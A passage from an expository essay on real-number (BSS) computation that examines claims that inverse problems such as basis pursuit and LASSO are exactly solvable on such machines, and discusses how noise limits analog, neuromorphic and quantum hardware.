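On the other hand, a BSS machine cannot compute exact square roots. Once the outcomes of its comparisons are fixed, its output is a fraction of two polynomials in the input x, and such a fraction can equal √x for only finitely many x. Each comparison has finitely many possible outcomes, so there are only countably many finite sequences of outcomes, and the machine is right for at most countably many of the uncountably many positive numbers. A Turing machine does not produce exact square roots either, but it can approximate them to any precision, which is all that the definition of a computable function requires.

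### Which inverse problems become solvable

*Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) states that a BSS machine can solve basis pursuit and LASSO exactly. Its theorems cover all real matrices and measurements of a given size, with the noise allowance δ or the weight λ as a further input. No solver this general exists on a Turing machine.

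The proof for basis pursuit rewrites the problem in terms of polynomials:

1. Write the unknown image as x = w − z, where no entry of w or z is negative. The sum of absolute values ‖x‖₁ can then be replaced by the sum of all entries of w and z, which is a polynomial.
2. Square both sides of the condition ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ δ, which turns it into a polynomial inequality.
3. Apply a known algorithm that minimises a polynomial subject to polynomial inequalities. It builds on Tarski's method, which uses only arithmetic and comparisons.

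The same method applies to LASSO, but Boche and colleagues exclude square-root LASSO because the quantity it minimises contains a square root.

The theorem for LASSO is correct. Once we fix which unknowns are positive, negative or zero, an optimal point has to satisfy linear equations. A BSS machine can solve these equations exactly, so it can try every combination of signs.

For basis pursuit, however, the theorem is false as stated if there are at least two measurements. Consider the problem

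minimise |x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃| subject to (ax₁ − 2)² + (x₂ − 2)² ≤ 1,

where a is positive. This is basis pursuit with δ = 1, two measurements and three unknowns, the last of which does not affect the measurements. The only solution has

x₂ = 2 − a/√(a² + 1).

The same counting argument as for √x shows that no BSS machine can return this number exactly for every a. The gap is in step 3 of the proof. A minimiser can involve square roots or roots of more complicated polynomials, so the algorithm can only describe it, for example as "the larger root of this polynomial".

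A BSS machine can use such a description to approximate the solution to any precision, by repeatedly halving an interval that contains the root. A weaker theorem is therefore true: given exact inputs, a BSS machine can approximate a solution of basis pursuit as closely as the user wants. A Turing machine with approximate inputs cannot, so the two models still differ. A BSS machine can also approximate a solution of square-root LASSO, because we can replace the square root with a new unknown t ≥ 0 such that t² = ‖Ax − y‖₂². Boche and colleagues note that approximate computation may avoid the problem with square roots.

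MRI measurements are complex numbers, and a BSS machine cannot exactly compute the size of a complex number u + iv, which is √(u² + v²). Boche and colleagues suggest minimising |u| + |v| instead, or approximating the original objective by a polynomial. They acknowledge that the polynomial approximation gives no bound on how far the new solution is from the original. As with the linear program, a tiny change in the objective can move the minimiser from one end of a segment to the other.

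These theorems also ignore running time. Boche and colleagues describe their result as purely theoretical because the number of steps may be far too large for practical use.

### Approximate inputs bring the limits back

The BSS machine loses its advantage if it receives approximations instead of exact numbers. According to Boche et al., Bastounis et al. and Colbrook et al. each proved that their limits also apply to BSS machines in this case.

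The impossibility proof for the linear program uses only the fact that a program reads finitely many approximations of the coefficients. If a BSS machine reads only approximations equal to ½, its exact arithmetic does not help, because it operates on the same fractions whichever coefficient is larger.

The proof that computable functions are continuous carries over for the same reason. It applies to every device that reads finitely many approximations, whatever the device does with them, so in this sense the barrier comes from the inexact input.

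Boche and colleagues reply that approximate inputs take away the BSS machine's main strength, so it unsurprisingly then behaves like a Turing machine. They are right that the two sets of theorems describe different models and do not contradict each other. But in most applications the inputs come from sensors, so they contain errors before any computation starts.

For example, suppose the coefficients are ½ and ½ − 10⁻⁶, and a measurement error of 10⁻⁵ reverses their order. A perfect BSS machine would then solve the wrong problem exactly. Exact arithmetic guarantees that the answer is correct for the measured values, which is not enough for a patient or a driver who needs it to be correct for the true quantities.

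### Analog and neuromorphic devices

An analog computer represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages and currents, which can vary continuously. Boche and colleagues mention biological computers made of living cells, but the most developed proposals are *neuromorphic* devices, whose design imitates networks of nerve cells. Many of these devices store data and calculate in the same place, whereas an ordinary computer uses much of its time and energy to move data between memory and processor. Boche and colleagues expect large energy savings and point to research at IBM, Intel and Samsung.

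Boche and colleagues add a second argument, based on computability. If the BSS model is an idealised description of neuromorphic and biological computers, as other researchers have conjectured, such devices might one day offer guarantees that digital ones cannot. Boche and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether anyone can build a BSS machine, since random noise might prevent exact computation.

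The energy argument does not depend on the computability argument. A neuromorphic chip can save energy without computing anything that a conventional digital computer cannot. Some neuromorphic chips, including IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, are digital, so the theorems about Turing machines apply to them in full.

The exact BSS model is also a doubtful guide to what analog devices can do. Boche and colleagues write that a problem no BSS machine can solve is very unlikely to be solvable on any analog hardware, but no BSS machine can compute exact square roots, which simple analog circuits approximate well. The model is too restrictive in allowing only arithmetic operations, and it unrealistically assumes perfect storage and comparison.

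Critics of *hypercomputation*, the idea of machines that can compute functions Turing machines cannot, question where the extra power would come from. In *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, Martin Davis (2004) points out that neural networks whose weights are arbitrary real numbers can compute uncomputable functions only because someone has put uncomputable numbers into them.

The same is true of some BSS machines. Suppose the program contains the limit of Specker's sequence, whose p-th binary digit is 1 exactly when program p halts. The machine can read any digit by repeatedly doubling this number and removing the whole part, so it can solve the halting problem. But no procedure could supply the constant. A voltage accurate to one part in a million holds only about 20 binary digits, enough to show whether about 20 programs halt, and a short table could do that too.

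Davis's objection does not fully apply to the theorems on inverse problems, which need exact inputs and comparisons but no uncomputable constants. Noise is the greater problem for these theorems. *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, by Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen (1998), covers a class of analog machines that includes neural networks. Under its assumptions, even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces these machines to the power of finite automata, which are weaker than Turing machines because they have finitely many states and no other memory.

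Digital computers are also built from noisy analog parts. They correct small errors by repeatedly restoring each voltage to one of two levels, which discards any finer information. An analog computer that protected its values this way would store only finitely many values in each cell.

A BSS machine identifies the larger of two numbers at once, however small the difference. Without such a correction, a real circuit comparing two nearly equal voltages may take a long time to settle, or noise may decide the outcome. Leslie Lamport argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical device can always make a discrete decision about a continuously varying input within a fixed time. This is the physical counterpart of the theorem that computable functions are continuous. Analog hardware may still be a good way to find approximate solutions, but the BSS theorems assume exact comparisons, so they give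 no reason to expect guarantees from it.

### Quantum computers

A standard quantum computer computes the same functions as a Turing machine, though it may compute some of them much faster. The state of n quantum bits is described by 2ⁿ complex numbers, called amplitudes, and each operation multiplies this list by a fixed table. An ordinary program can carry out these multiplications to any precision and then calculate the probability of each result. If the quantum computer gives the right answer with probability at least ⅔, the program can therefore find that answer. For 50 quantum bits there are already about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, so the simulation can be far too slow to use, but the limits in the computability theorems hold for any amount of time. (The tables must contain computable numbers. An uncomputable entry would be as impossible to supply as the limit of Specker's sequence.)

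A quantum computer's amplitudes vary continuously, but its user cannot read them exactly. Each measurement returns ordinary bits, and repeating the computation a million times typically determines a probability only to within about 0.001.

Boche and colleagues also mention quantum simulation, in which researchers use one controllable quantum system to imitate another. An analog quantum simulator has continuous settings, such as the strength of a magnetic field. Researchers can adjust these only to limited accuracy, so the objections about noise also apply.

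Approximate inputs limit quantum computers in the same way as they limit randomised programs. If a quantum computer reads approximations of the linear program's two coefficients and always stops, it cannot guarantee finding the correct end with probability above ½.
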